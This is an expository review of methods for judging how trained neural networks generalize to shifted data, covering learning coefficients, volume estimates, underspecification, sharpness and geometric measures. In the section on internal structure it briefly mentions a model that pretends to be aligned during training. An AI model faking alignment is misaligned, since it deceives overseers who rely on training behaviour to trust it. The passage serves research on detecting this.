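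The proofs assume that the model can reach the lowest possible loss and that the loss is an analytic function. Muta and Imaizumi checked the rank inequality on small networks. With the smooth activation function GELU, twice the estimated coefficient was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU, which isn't analytic, the results didn't clearly support the inequality. All the networks computed the zero function by construction, so the experiments didn't test whether trained networks with lower coefficients generalize better. Muta and Imaizumi cite earlier work by Lau and colleagues as evidence that they do.

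A further limitation is that a lower local coefficient can give a better bound without giving a better model, as one of their worked examples shows. The example is a two-layer linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, which has 26 weights. They describe three settings of these weights that compute exactly the same function but have local coefficients of 7, 10.5 and 7. All three therefore have the same accuracy on any dataset, from the source or the target.

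### Measuring the volume directly

The learning coefficient describes how fast the low-loss region shrinks, but not how large it is. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates its size. Weights near the trained network's count as part of the region if the average KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities is small, usually within 0.01 nats. The region is weighted by the distribution used to initialize the weights, so the result is the probability that random initial weights would already behave like the trained network.

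The basic method picks random directions from the trained weights and measures how far the weights can move along each one before the outputs change too much. The volume depends on these distances raised to the power of the number of parameters, so a few very long directions account for most of it. Random sampling almost never finds them in a large network, so the basic estimate is typically too low by a factor with millions of digits. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often, using statistics that the optimizer Adam already collects during training. Since the method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

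For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The volume shrank during training, as expected for a network learning more complex behaviour.

They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had trained to do badly on a set of held-out images while still fitting its training data. This poisoned network generalized worse and ended with the smaller volume. The difference in volume remained when they measured it on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This result is promising for a developer without test labels, but they produced the bad generalization artificially, and the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training.

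Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. When they changed the cut-off for Pythia, the estimated volume scaled as the cut-off raised to the power of half the parameter count, as in a regular model. Studies of the local learning coefficient find lower exponents. They suspect the difference comes from using output probabilities instead of training loss, or from weighting by the initial distribution.

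### Requirements and behaviour under shift

The criteria differ most in the data and computation they require.

| Criterion | Data and other inputs | Main computation | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIC | Labelled training data, a prior, weights that fit exactly | Determinant of an $n\times n$ matrix | Linear models on random features |
| Gibbs-based AIC | Labelled training data, a prior and, in practice, validation data | Posterior sampling | Random feature models, 200 examples |
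| Gibbs-based BIC | Labelled training data, a prior | Posterior sampling and a KL divergence | Random feature models, 200 examples |
| WBIC | Labelled training data, a prior | Sampling from a wider posterior | Random feature models, 200 examples |
| Local learning coefficient | Labelled training data, trained weights | Thousands of noisy gradient steps | Transformer language models |
| Local volume | Unlabelled inputs, trained weights, initial distribution | Searches along 100 or more directions | Language model with 31 million parameters |

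None of the experiments described here compares a criterion with accuracy on a shifted dataset, although Nakai and colleagues have done so for sharpness measures. Local volume is the only one of these criteria that requires no labels, so a developer could also measure it on inputs from the target distribution. Scherlis and Belrose measured it on inputs like those the networks were trained on.

A shift can also turn a flat direction into a steep one. In a handwritten-digit dataset Scherlis and Belrose used, some pixels were blank in every validation image. The weights attached to those pixels had no effect on the outputs, so they enlarged the network's region. If the training images are blank there too, these weights also add nothing to the learning coefficient. But if a new scanner leaves marks at those pixels, the same weights will affect the predictions, even though the training images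 contained no information about what values they should have.

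## Why training data alone leave behaviour on new inputs undetermined

The weights attached to permanently blank pixels are one case of a limit that applies to every score computed from source data. The limit follows from three premises:

1. Source data show whether a model's predictions are right only for inputs that occur in the source.
2. Two models can make the same predictions for all of those inputs and different predictions for others.
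3. A score that depends only on predictions for source inputs has the same value for both models.

Such a score therefore can't tell a developer which of the two models will do better on a target that contains other inputs.

A contrived example is enough to establish the second premise. We can add to the tumour network a line of code that reverses its answer whenever a slide has a colour that never occurs at the three training hospitals. The altered network has exactly the same accuracy on source images but gives the opposite answer for every slide with such a colour.

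Under the third premise, the information criteria can't distinguish the altered network from the original if both have the same prior, even though several of them use more than the trained model's predictions. The marginal likelihood also depends on the prior, and the learning coefficient depends on the loss at nearby parameter settings. But the extra line of code changes no prediction for a source image at any setting of the weights, so WAIC, the marginal likelihood and the learning coefficient stay the same. A developer would still reject the altered network by assuming that an odd colour doesn't reverse a diagnosis, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the source data.

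### Two features that agree in training

The same problem arises without contrived code. Suppose each tissue patch has two yes-or-no features, abnormal cells and a dark stain, and the correct answer is "tumour" exactly when the cells are abnormal. Model A predicts "tumour" when the cells are abnormal, and model B predicts it when the stain is dark. The table shows the share of each kind of patch in two possible sources and in the target.

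| Cells | Stain | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Source, always agree | Source, 99% agree | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Dark | Tumour | Tumour | Tumour | 50% | 49.5% | 25% |
| Abnormal | Light | Tumour | Tumour | Normal | 0% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Normal | Dark | Normal | Normal | Tumour | 0% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Normal | Light | Normal | Normal | Normal | 50% | 49.5% | 25% |

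If the features always agree in the source, both models have zero held-out error, however large the held-out set. On the target, model A is still always right, but model B is wrong on 50% of patches. Two other rules also fit the source perfectly, one answering "tumour" if either feature is present and the other only if both are. Each is wrong on 25% of target patches. This is pure covariate shift, since the correct answer for each kind of patch is the same in the source and the target.

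If the features agree on 99% of source patches, a held-out set of 1,000 will contain about ten disagreements, which model A gets right and model B gets wrong. The chance that the set contains no disagreement is about 1 in 23,000, so the developer will almost certainly rank the two models correctly. But model B's estimated accuracy from the held-out set is about 99%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, while its accuracy on the target is 50%. A developer who had trained only model B might well release it. If the features agree on 99.9% of source patches, there is a 37% chance that the held-out set contains no disagreement, in which case the developer cannot use it to rank the models either.

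Sorting the ten errors by cells and stain would show that model B fails whenever the two features disagree, so its target error must equal the share of target patches where they disagree. But the developer has to think of sorting by stain, and measuring that share requires target inputs, which have their own limits as evidence.

A held-out set can also rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose the cell feature matches the correct answer 95% of the time everywhere, while the stain matches it 99% of the time in the source and 50% in the target. Model B, which relies on the stain, is then more accurate on held-out data but much less accurate after deployment. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure, because the best predictor for the source has to use the unreliable feature.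 One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. They reserve the term underspecification for cases where a training procedure could return many models with similar held-out performance, and nothing in the procedure favours the ones that work elsewhere.

### The Bayesian reply

John Wentworth's blog post *Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* may offer a way to choose between models that fit the training data equally well. It compares two models of a 100-sided die, one that assumes the die is fair and one that learns the frequency of each face. When the simulated die was fair, the gap between their cross-validation scores did not grow with more data, because both models ended up making the same predictions. The marginal likelihood increasingly favoured the fair-die model, which had predicted well from the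 start.

Coin flips are a simpler example of the same result. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, a model that assumes a fair coin and a model with a uniform prior over the coin's bias both predict a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. Yet the evidence for the fair-coin model is about 25 times higher because of the Occam factor.

Wentworth points out that the two die models differ about more than future rolls. The fair-die model also implies the die is physically symmetric, which could be checked with calipers. Similarly, if two models predict alike on the training distribution but differ elsewhere, the evidence may still favour one of them and so help avoid a failure of generalization. Wentworth doesn't call this a guarantee, since it requires data with some evidence relevant to generalization and reasonably accurate priors.

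Both conditions are hard to meet in the two-feature example. If the features always agree in the source, the rule that uses cells and the rule that uses stain both give every training label a probability of 1. Their evidence is equal, so training doesn't change the odds between them.

The evidence can differ if each model has to learn its rule. Suppose the cell model must find the right rule among 1,024 equally likely rules about shape, while the stain model has only two equally likely rules to choose from. One rule of each kind fits the training data. The evidence is then 1/1,024 for the cell model and 1/2 for the stain model, or 512 to 1 in favour of the shortcut. More source data will not change this ratio as long as the two features always agree.

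When the stain and cell features agree on 99% of examples, the data can overcome the prior. If the stain model assigns its answers a probability of 99%, its log-likelihood averages about 0.056 nats per example less than the cell model's, and the evidence starts to favour the cell model after about 110 examples. But a held-out set would also have ranked the two models correctly in this case. When the features always agree, the developer can get the right answer only by building it into the prior, for instance by using pathologists' knowledge that stains vary between hospitals.

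The shortcut is often easier for networks to learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three types of network on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. On images of simple shapes, all three types relied on colour far more than on any other cue.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether a trade-off like the one above predicts which feature a network uses. For each feature, they added the cost of describing a rule that uses it to the cost of encoding the training labels with that rule:

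$$\text{total cost}=L(\text{rule})+N\times\text{average log loss}.$$

They estimated $L$ from the extra loss a network accumulates while learning the feature, much as the early terms of the marginal likelihood penalize slow learning. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples $N$, so simple rules are preferred on small datasets and accurate ones on large datasets.

The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour was a simple cue but less accurate than its shape. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In another set, the images carried watermarks that were harder to learn than shape and predicted the label better only in the training environments. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all the configurations,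 the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976.

The watermark result is a serious problem for the Bayesian reply, although the features in this test were cleanly separable and real ones seldom are. A criterion based on predictive accuracy on the source data will eventually favour any cue that improves that accuracy, including one that fails everywhere else. More source data can therefore make performance on the target worse.

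### Weights that keep their prior

When the training data leave several possibilities open, averaging over the posterior can do much worse than choosing a single model if the new inputs differ from the training data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares an ordinarily trained residual network with predictions averaged over an accurate sample from the posterior. The averaged predictions were more than 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated versions their accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

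Some pixels, such as those near the corners of MNIST images, are always zero in the training data, so their weights don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats each weight independently, the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior, and every draw from the posterior gives them random values. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes them to zero, where the prior density is highest.

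The difference matters only when the pixels are nonzero. Suppose noise raises 100 of them to an intensity of 1, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The input to each first-layer unit then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary network is unaffected because its weights on these pixels are zero.

Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general result. If all the training inputs satisfy some linear relation, training leaves the prior distribution over the corresponding combination of weights unchanged. For example, if two pixels always have the same intensity, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. A similar result holds for the small patches that a convolutional layer processes. Noise in new inputs is especially harmful because it breaks many of these relations at once.

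Neither the marginal likelihood nor WAIC can detect the problem, because both stay the same whether a blank pixel's weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.001 or 1,000. Yet the two priors can lead to completely different predictions for a noisy image. In this case the source data contain none of the evidence that Wentworth's argument requires.

As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose changing the prior. Their prior gives weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, which amounts to assuming that the model should ignore changes in those directions. It made the averaged predictions considerably more robust to noise and to a change of dataset.

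The new prior did not help when the training images contained a shortcut. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. With the new prior, a fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0%, and a convolutional network's stayed at about 64%. The ten pixels vary a lot during training, so the new prior allows them large weights. A prior that guards against noise in unused pixels can therefore make a network rely more on a misleading feature.

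### Underspecification in practice

Before 2020, researchers had studied sets of equally accurate models under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". D'Amour and colleagues then showed how much such models can differ on data from outside the source distribution, even when they come from the same training procedure.

A simple epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious, shows how this happens. Early in an epidemic, case numbers grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. If one disease has $\beta=0.3$ and $D=5$ and another has $\beta=0.15$ and $D=20$, case numbers for both grow by about 10% a day at first. At the peak, however, about 6% of the population is infected with the first disease, compared with 30% for the second.

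D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that another team had pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

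| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on the corrupted ones. The exact marginal likelihood couldn't have separated the copies either, because they had the same architecture and training data, and marginal likelihood is defined for a model and its prior rather than for one set of trained weights.

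However, random seeds explain only the differences between copies. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images, where their average accuracy dropped by 56 points, far more than the 2.4-point spread between them. A developer who trained several copies and measured their disagreement would learn something about how unstable the training procedure is, but could still miss a failure they all share.

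D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models performed about equally well on new British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two sets of participants was only 0.135.

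In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model on audiobooks six times, starting from the same weights but using different random seeds. The word error rate varied across runs by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Choosing the run with the lowest error on held-out audiobooks would have meant choosing the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

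Six runs are too few to suggest that this reversal is typical. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the seed's effect on differences in error between demographic groups but didn't eliminate it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to the uncertainty in comparisons of medical-imaging models, so more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

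### How data shape internal structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how the network generalizes. The paper focuses on AI alignment, defined as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Most alignment methods change the training data, but networks with the same loss can compute their outputs in different ways and behave differently after deployment. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that only pretends to be aligned and behaves in training exactly as an aligned model would.

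They use the learning coefficient $\lambda$ to describe which solution the posterior favours. Let $U$ and $V$ be regions of parameter space around two solutions, with training losses $L_U$ and $L_V$. For $n$ examples,

$$\log\frac{p(U)}{p(V)}\approx n\,(L_V-L_U)+(\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\log n.$$

If $U$ is the simpler solution, with a coefficient lower by 5 and a loss 0.01 nats higher, the posterior favours it until there are about 4,200 examples. If the losses are equal, the posterior favours $U$ at every large $n$, and more strongly as $n$ grows. The formula does not depend on the target, so the favoured solution may be the intended rule or a shortcut.

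The formula describes Bayesian inference, and it is still a hypothesis that ordinary training favours the same solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also discuss two objections to their programme. One is that empirical methods alone may be enough for developers, and the other is that the necessary understanding may be unattainable.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on data from the training distribution. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, most networks either accepted nearly all the strings, which is consistent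 with counting, or rejected most of them, which is consistent with checking the nesting.

The rule a network learned depended on its depth, its weight decay and the random seed. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Weight decay, which is supposed to favour simpler solutions, made nesting more common in two-layer networks and counting more common in three-layer networks. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on the network, and a developer can't assume that a preference for simplicity will lead to the intended rule.

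Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the outcome by adding training strings that both rules classify identically. They chose the strings by estimating how each would affect the learning coefficients of the two solutions. With the original data, 100 retrained networks had an average accuracy of 31% on the incorrectly nested strings. When they added strings that were almost correctly nested, all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of each parenthesis instead raised the average to 49.7%, although these strings affected the learning coefficients differently than intended. Training data can therefore influence which rule a network learns even when both rules fit the data equally well.

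The networks' internals also contained information that their outputs on source data did not. Li and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that determine how much weight each position in the string receives, tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads on source data usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The heads weren't always the cause, since disabling one common type made networks follow the nesting rule more often. To confirm that the heads predicted the rule, Li and colleagues needed many networks whose answers on the new strings they could check, which a developer with one network and only source data doesn't have.

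## Tests of source-only measures on shifted data

Training data can't determine how a network treats unfamiliar inputs, but a measure computed from that data might still be a useful guide. Researchers can test this by training many networks, computing the measure for each, and checking whether it ranks the networks in the same order as their performance on shifted data does.

The first large tests of this kind used ordinary held-out data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared 40 measures on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. PAC-Bayes bounds and some measures of sharpness (how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change) tracked the gap between training and test accuracy well, but many measures of weight size did not. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues argued in response, in *In Search of Robust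 Measures of Generalization* (2020), that such results depend strongly on the experimental conditions. A measure that does well on average can still rank networks in the wrong order whenever one particular setting, such as the learning rate, changes.

Nakai and colleagues extended this work to shifted images in 2026, and added the penalty terms of AIC, TIC and WAIC to the measures.

### Three architectures and forty measures

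The experiment covers 12,975 training runs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Each network is a plain three-layer network, a residual network, or a Network in Network (NiN), a design from 2013. Within each architecture, the runs differ in optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed. The NiN runs also differ in depth and width.

The shifted data are two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. One contains corrupted images, and the other contains sequences in which a perturbation changes an image step by step. For the perturbed images, the main correlation analysis uses only Gaussian noise at a single severity, a narrow sample of the shifts that might occur in deployment.

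Nakai and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training images and kept the other 20% for validation. They computed 40 measures, including these:

- Plain sharpness: move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and record the rise.
- Scaled sharpness: add random noise to the weights several times, take the largest rise in loss, and multiply it by how far the weights have moved since initialization.
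- Input gradient: how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the pixels.

Nakai and colleagues test only the penalty terms of the information criteria, without the training loss that normally accompanies them. The AIC term is twice the number of parameters. The TIC term uses only the diagonals of its two matrices. The WAIC term requires draws from the posterior, for which they substitute networks with randomly disabled units or, if the network was trained without dropout, with noise added to the weights. The results therefore apply to rough versions of the penalties rather than the full criteria.

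None of the 40 measures estimates the marginal likelihood. The closest are the PAC-Bayes bounds, but their "posterior" here is only random noise added to the trained weights. One of these bounds gives exactly the same ranking results as the length of the weight vector.

### Ranking runs that differ in one setting

The main target is the shifted gap, training accuracy minus accuracy on the shifted images. To see whether a measure tracks it, Nakai and colleagues group runs that differ in one setting and compare every pair within each group. A pair scores +1 if the run with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 for a tie. They average the scores within each group and then across groups. Without ties, a score of 0.2 means the measure orders 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

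The table gives averages over the three architectures. The clean gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Measure | Clean gap | Shifted gap, corrupted | Shifted gap, perturbed | Clean test minus corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled sharpness | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Input gradient | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| TIC penalty | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| WAIC penalty | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
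| Training loss | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| AIC penalty | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

All these correlations are weak. Scaled sharpness, one of the best measures, orders about 60% of pairs correctly on corrupted images and 65% on perturbed ones. The TIC and WAIC penalties predict the shifted gap better than the clean gap, so a developer who tested them only on clean images would have discarded them.

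Much of this signal comes from one architecture. On corrupted images, the TIC penalty orders about 66% of pairs correctly for NiN, but only 54% for the residual networks and 53% for the plain ones. The AIC penalty can't rank the plain networks or the residual networks, because the runs within each of those two groups all have the same number of parameters. The NiN networks vary in size, and the larger ones tended to have smaller shifted gaps, the opposite of what the AIC penalty implies.

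The last column of the table concerns a different target. The shifted gap has two parts:

$$\text{training}-\text{shifted}=(\text{training}-\text{clean test})+(\text{clean test}-\text{shifted}).$$

Across all the residual networks, plain sharpness had a correlation of 0.45 with the clean gap, −0.33 with the drop from clean to corrupted images, and 0.30 with the sum of the two. The sharper networks tended to have larger clean gaps but lose less accuracy to corruption, perhaps because they had less accuracy to lose. The TIC penalty behaved the same way, with correlations of 0.40, −0.35 and 0.25. Whether these measures "predict robustness" in residual networks therefore depends on whether the researcher subtracts corrupted accuracy from training accuracy or from clean test accuracy.

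Nakai and colleagues also compute sign errors to look for failures that an average can hide. They take two configurations that differ in one setting and compare each run of one with each run of the other. With five random seeds per configuration, there are 25 comparisons. If the order by the measure differs from the order by the gap in ten of them, the sign error is 0.4. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

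For NiN on corrupted images, many measures, including the information criteria, do clearly better than guessing when the configurations differ in weight decay. When the configurations differ in learning rate, many measures are close to guessing or worse, and some comparisons are badly wrong. The learning rate is one of the settings developers tune most often, so a good average score isn't enough to trust a measure in a particular search.

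### Choosing a single run

A developer eventually has to pick one network. Nakai and colleagues simulate this with 26 sets of candidates, each containing runs of one architecture from one hyperparameter search, judged on one kind of shifted image. They pick the run with, for example, the lowest sharpness or the highest validation accuracy, and calculate its normalized regret:

$$\frac{\text{gap of the chosen run}-\text{smallest gap in the set}}{\text{largest gap in the set}-\text{smallest gap in the set}}.$$

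Regret is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst. If the gaps in a set range from 10 to 40 points and the chosen run has a gap of 14, the regret is 4/30, or 0.13.

The main analysis includes only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01. The table gives the average regret with and without this cutoff.

| Basis for choosing | With cutoff | Without cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled sharpness | 0.132 | 0.071 |
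| Input gradient | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Plain sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| TIC penalty | 0.175 | 0.144 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| WAIC penalty | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| AIC penalty | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.370 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.753 | 0.590 |

With the cutoff, scaled sharpness has the lowest regret, but its lead over validation accuracy is uncertain. The 95% intervals are 0.084 to 0.188 for scaled sharpness and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy. These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the 26 sets as independent, even though sets can share training runs. The best of 40 measures will also look good partly by luck. On corrupted images, the two measures have similar regret, at 0.160 for scaled sharpness and 0.170 for validation accuracy.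 Most of the difference comes from the perturbed images, where their regrets are 0.104 and 0.186.

Plain sharpness does better in an analysis where every network in a set faces corruption of the same severity. Its regret stays between 0.05 and 0.14 at all five severities, while that of validation accuracy is 0.13 at the mildest and 0.37 at the strongest. Validation accuracy may therefore become less useful as the images move further from the source. But each severity has only four to ten sets, and the rankings are unstable. None of the five best measures at the mildest severity is among the five best at the next.

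The information criteria have an average regret of 0.242, but the three criteria differ widely. The TIC penalty is about as good as validation accuracy, the WAIC penalty is slightly worse, and the AIC penalty is not much better than random choice. The average also varies with architecture. It is 0.173 for the plain networks, where random choice scores 0.389, but 0.332 for the residual networks, where random choice scores 0.364. Of the three architectures, the residual networks are the closest to those in current use.

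Validation loss did worse than random choice, but validation accuracy did well. This may be because networks with almost no training loss are often very confident even when they are wrong.

Confidence also complicates the results for sharpness and input gradients. Suppose a two-class network assigns an image the correct class with log-odds of 5. If we double the weights of its last layer, the log-odds become 10 and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels becomes about 74 times smaller, but the network still classifies every image the same way. These measures may therefore partly reflect how closely and confidently a network has fitted its training data. Training loss gives similar information with far less computation, and its regret of 0.195 isn't much higher than theirs.

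### The gap, the cutoff and shifted accuracy

Regret here concerns the shifted gap, so the results don't directly show which measure would select the most accurate model for deployment. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not set the cutoff in advance. The cutoff removes about a quarter of the runs and narrows the range of training loss, which is one of the measures under test.

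The cutoff does, however, bring the shifted gap close to the error rate on the shifted images, which is what a developer cares about. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69 nats, so an average training loss of 0.01 allows errors on at most 1.4% of the training images. Every eligible run therefore has a training accuracy of at least 98.6%, and its shifted gap is within 1.4 points of its shifted error rate. If the gaps in a set of runs differ by much more than that, choosing the run with the smallest gap is almost the same as choosing the one with the highest shifted accuracy.

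Without the cutoff, a poorly trained network can have the smallest gap in its set, so picking it would count as an excellent choice. This probably explains why scaled sharpness improves from 0.132 to 0.071 when the cutoff is removed, while validation accuracy worsens from 0.178 to 0.300. A barely trained network has weights near their starting values, which lowers its scaled sharpness. Using validation accuracy correctly leads the developer to avoid such a network, but this results in high regret. The results with the cutoff are therefore the better guide to deployment, even though the threshold was arbitrary.

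A developer with labelled images from another shift could use them to decide which measure to trust. Nakai and colleagues tested this with corrupted and perturbed images. When they chose the measure that worked best on corrupted images and applied it to perturbed ones, the regret was 0.196. It was 0.159 when they chose a measure by its performance on the clean gap, and 0.377 when they chose a network at random. In the opposite direction, the regrets were 0.274, 0.207 and 0.421. The labelled shifted images brought no improvement over clean ones, even though both shifts consisted of Gaussian noise. The test used only ten sets, so the differences are uncertain.

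### Geometry of the features

Sharpness and the information criteria are based mostly on the function a network computes and its loss, while other recent predictors are based on its internal representations. An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in this feature space. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) ask whether the arrangement of source images in this space predicts how useful the features will be for new tasks.

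The images of one class form a cloud of points. If a network separates its classes well, they stay separable even after a random projection throws away most of the dimensions. Let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of dimensions at which this still succeeds at least half the time. The theory behind the method gives

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{U\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

$P$ is the number of classes, $D$ is the effective dimension of the clouds and $R$ is their effective radius. $U$ is the effective utility, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed a class more than is needed to separate it. $D$, $R$ and $U$ all give more weight to the points that matter for drawing the boundary.

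Chou and colleagues found that a lower dimension and a lower utility both predict worse results on new tasks, even though the formula implies that a lower dimension makes the source classes easier to separate. They attribute this to the network specializing too much, keeping only a few features that are enough for the source classes and discarding others that a new task might need. This pattern holds only for networks that have already learned the source task. Untrained networks also have a high dimension, but they generalize poorly.

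Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decays and optimizers. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. To measure performance on new data, they froze the features and trained a new final layer on labelled images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The effective dimension and utility predicted the accuracy of this new layer across architectures, while source accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor.

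This shift differs from the tumour network's because the new images belong to new classes and the developer has labels for them. It would be more like reusing the tumour network's features to recognise another disease.

They then applied the measures to 20 PyTorch architectures that each come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, the source dataset. For one of the smaller RegNet models, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% with the older weights to 79.7% with the newer ones, but the effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2. With a new final layer, the newer weights were less accurate than the older ones at recognising car models (40.5% against 54.0%) and aircraft (23.0% against 40.4%).

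The geometric measures gave a clear prediction for 14 of the 20 pairs of weights in the paper's table of results. Over nine new datasets, they identified the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Source accuracy was correct in about 40 of the same 126 comparisons (32%). Chou and colleagues report 37% for source accuracy, but that figure seems to cover all 20 pairs, since it matches 67 correct answers out of 180.

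However, always choosing the older weights does almost as well, and is right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 pairs. Their whole advantage over the simpler rule comes from the exception, Wide ResNet, for which they correctly favoured the newer weights. The experiment is good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can come with less reusable features, but weaker evidence that developers can use geometric measures to detect when this has happened.

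The measures also failed on the two largest vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They were right in one of nine comparisons for one model and four of nine for the other. If the developer retrains the whole network instead of just the last layer, both sets of weights perform about equally well.

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images with the original classes. On these images, source test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one, and the relation between compression and accuracy didn't hold. A developer using these measures therefore needs to know in advance whether the target data will contain new classes or only altered images.

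### Torsion and curvature

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, address a narrower choice. During training, developers save copies of the network, known as checkpoints, and must decide which to keep. The method uses labelled source images only:

1. Compute the features of a sample of images from each class.
2. Within each class, link two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs.
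3. Calculate the torsion of each class's network of links. This is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of its normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the links connect the images.
4. Calculate the curvature of each link, which is high when the two images have nearly the same neighbours.
5. Average both quantities over the classes.

If three images form a chain with two equally strong links, the product of the eigenvalues is 2, the torsion is 0.69 and the curvature of both links is 0. Linking the two end images as well raises the product to 2.25, the torsion to 0.81 and the curvature of every link to 0.5. Torsion therefore reflects how many alternative routes connect the images, and curvature reflects how much their neighbourhoods overlap.

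Hazratian and Zia found that checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature were more accurate on shifted images. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with accuracy on shifted images was −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. Both correlations grew stronger as the image corruption became more severe. They collapsed or reversed when the researchers shuffled the labels or features or rewired the links, but mostly held when the feature space was rotated. The measures therefore depend on how the network arranges its classes.

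Two simpler statistics in the same table had stronger correlations, −0.91 for the length of the feature vectors and 0.93 for their anisotropy, or how unevenly they spread over the possible directions. Building the graphs therefore did not improve prediction over statistics that take a few lines of code to compute.

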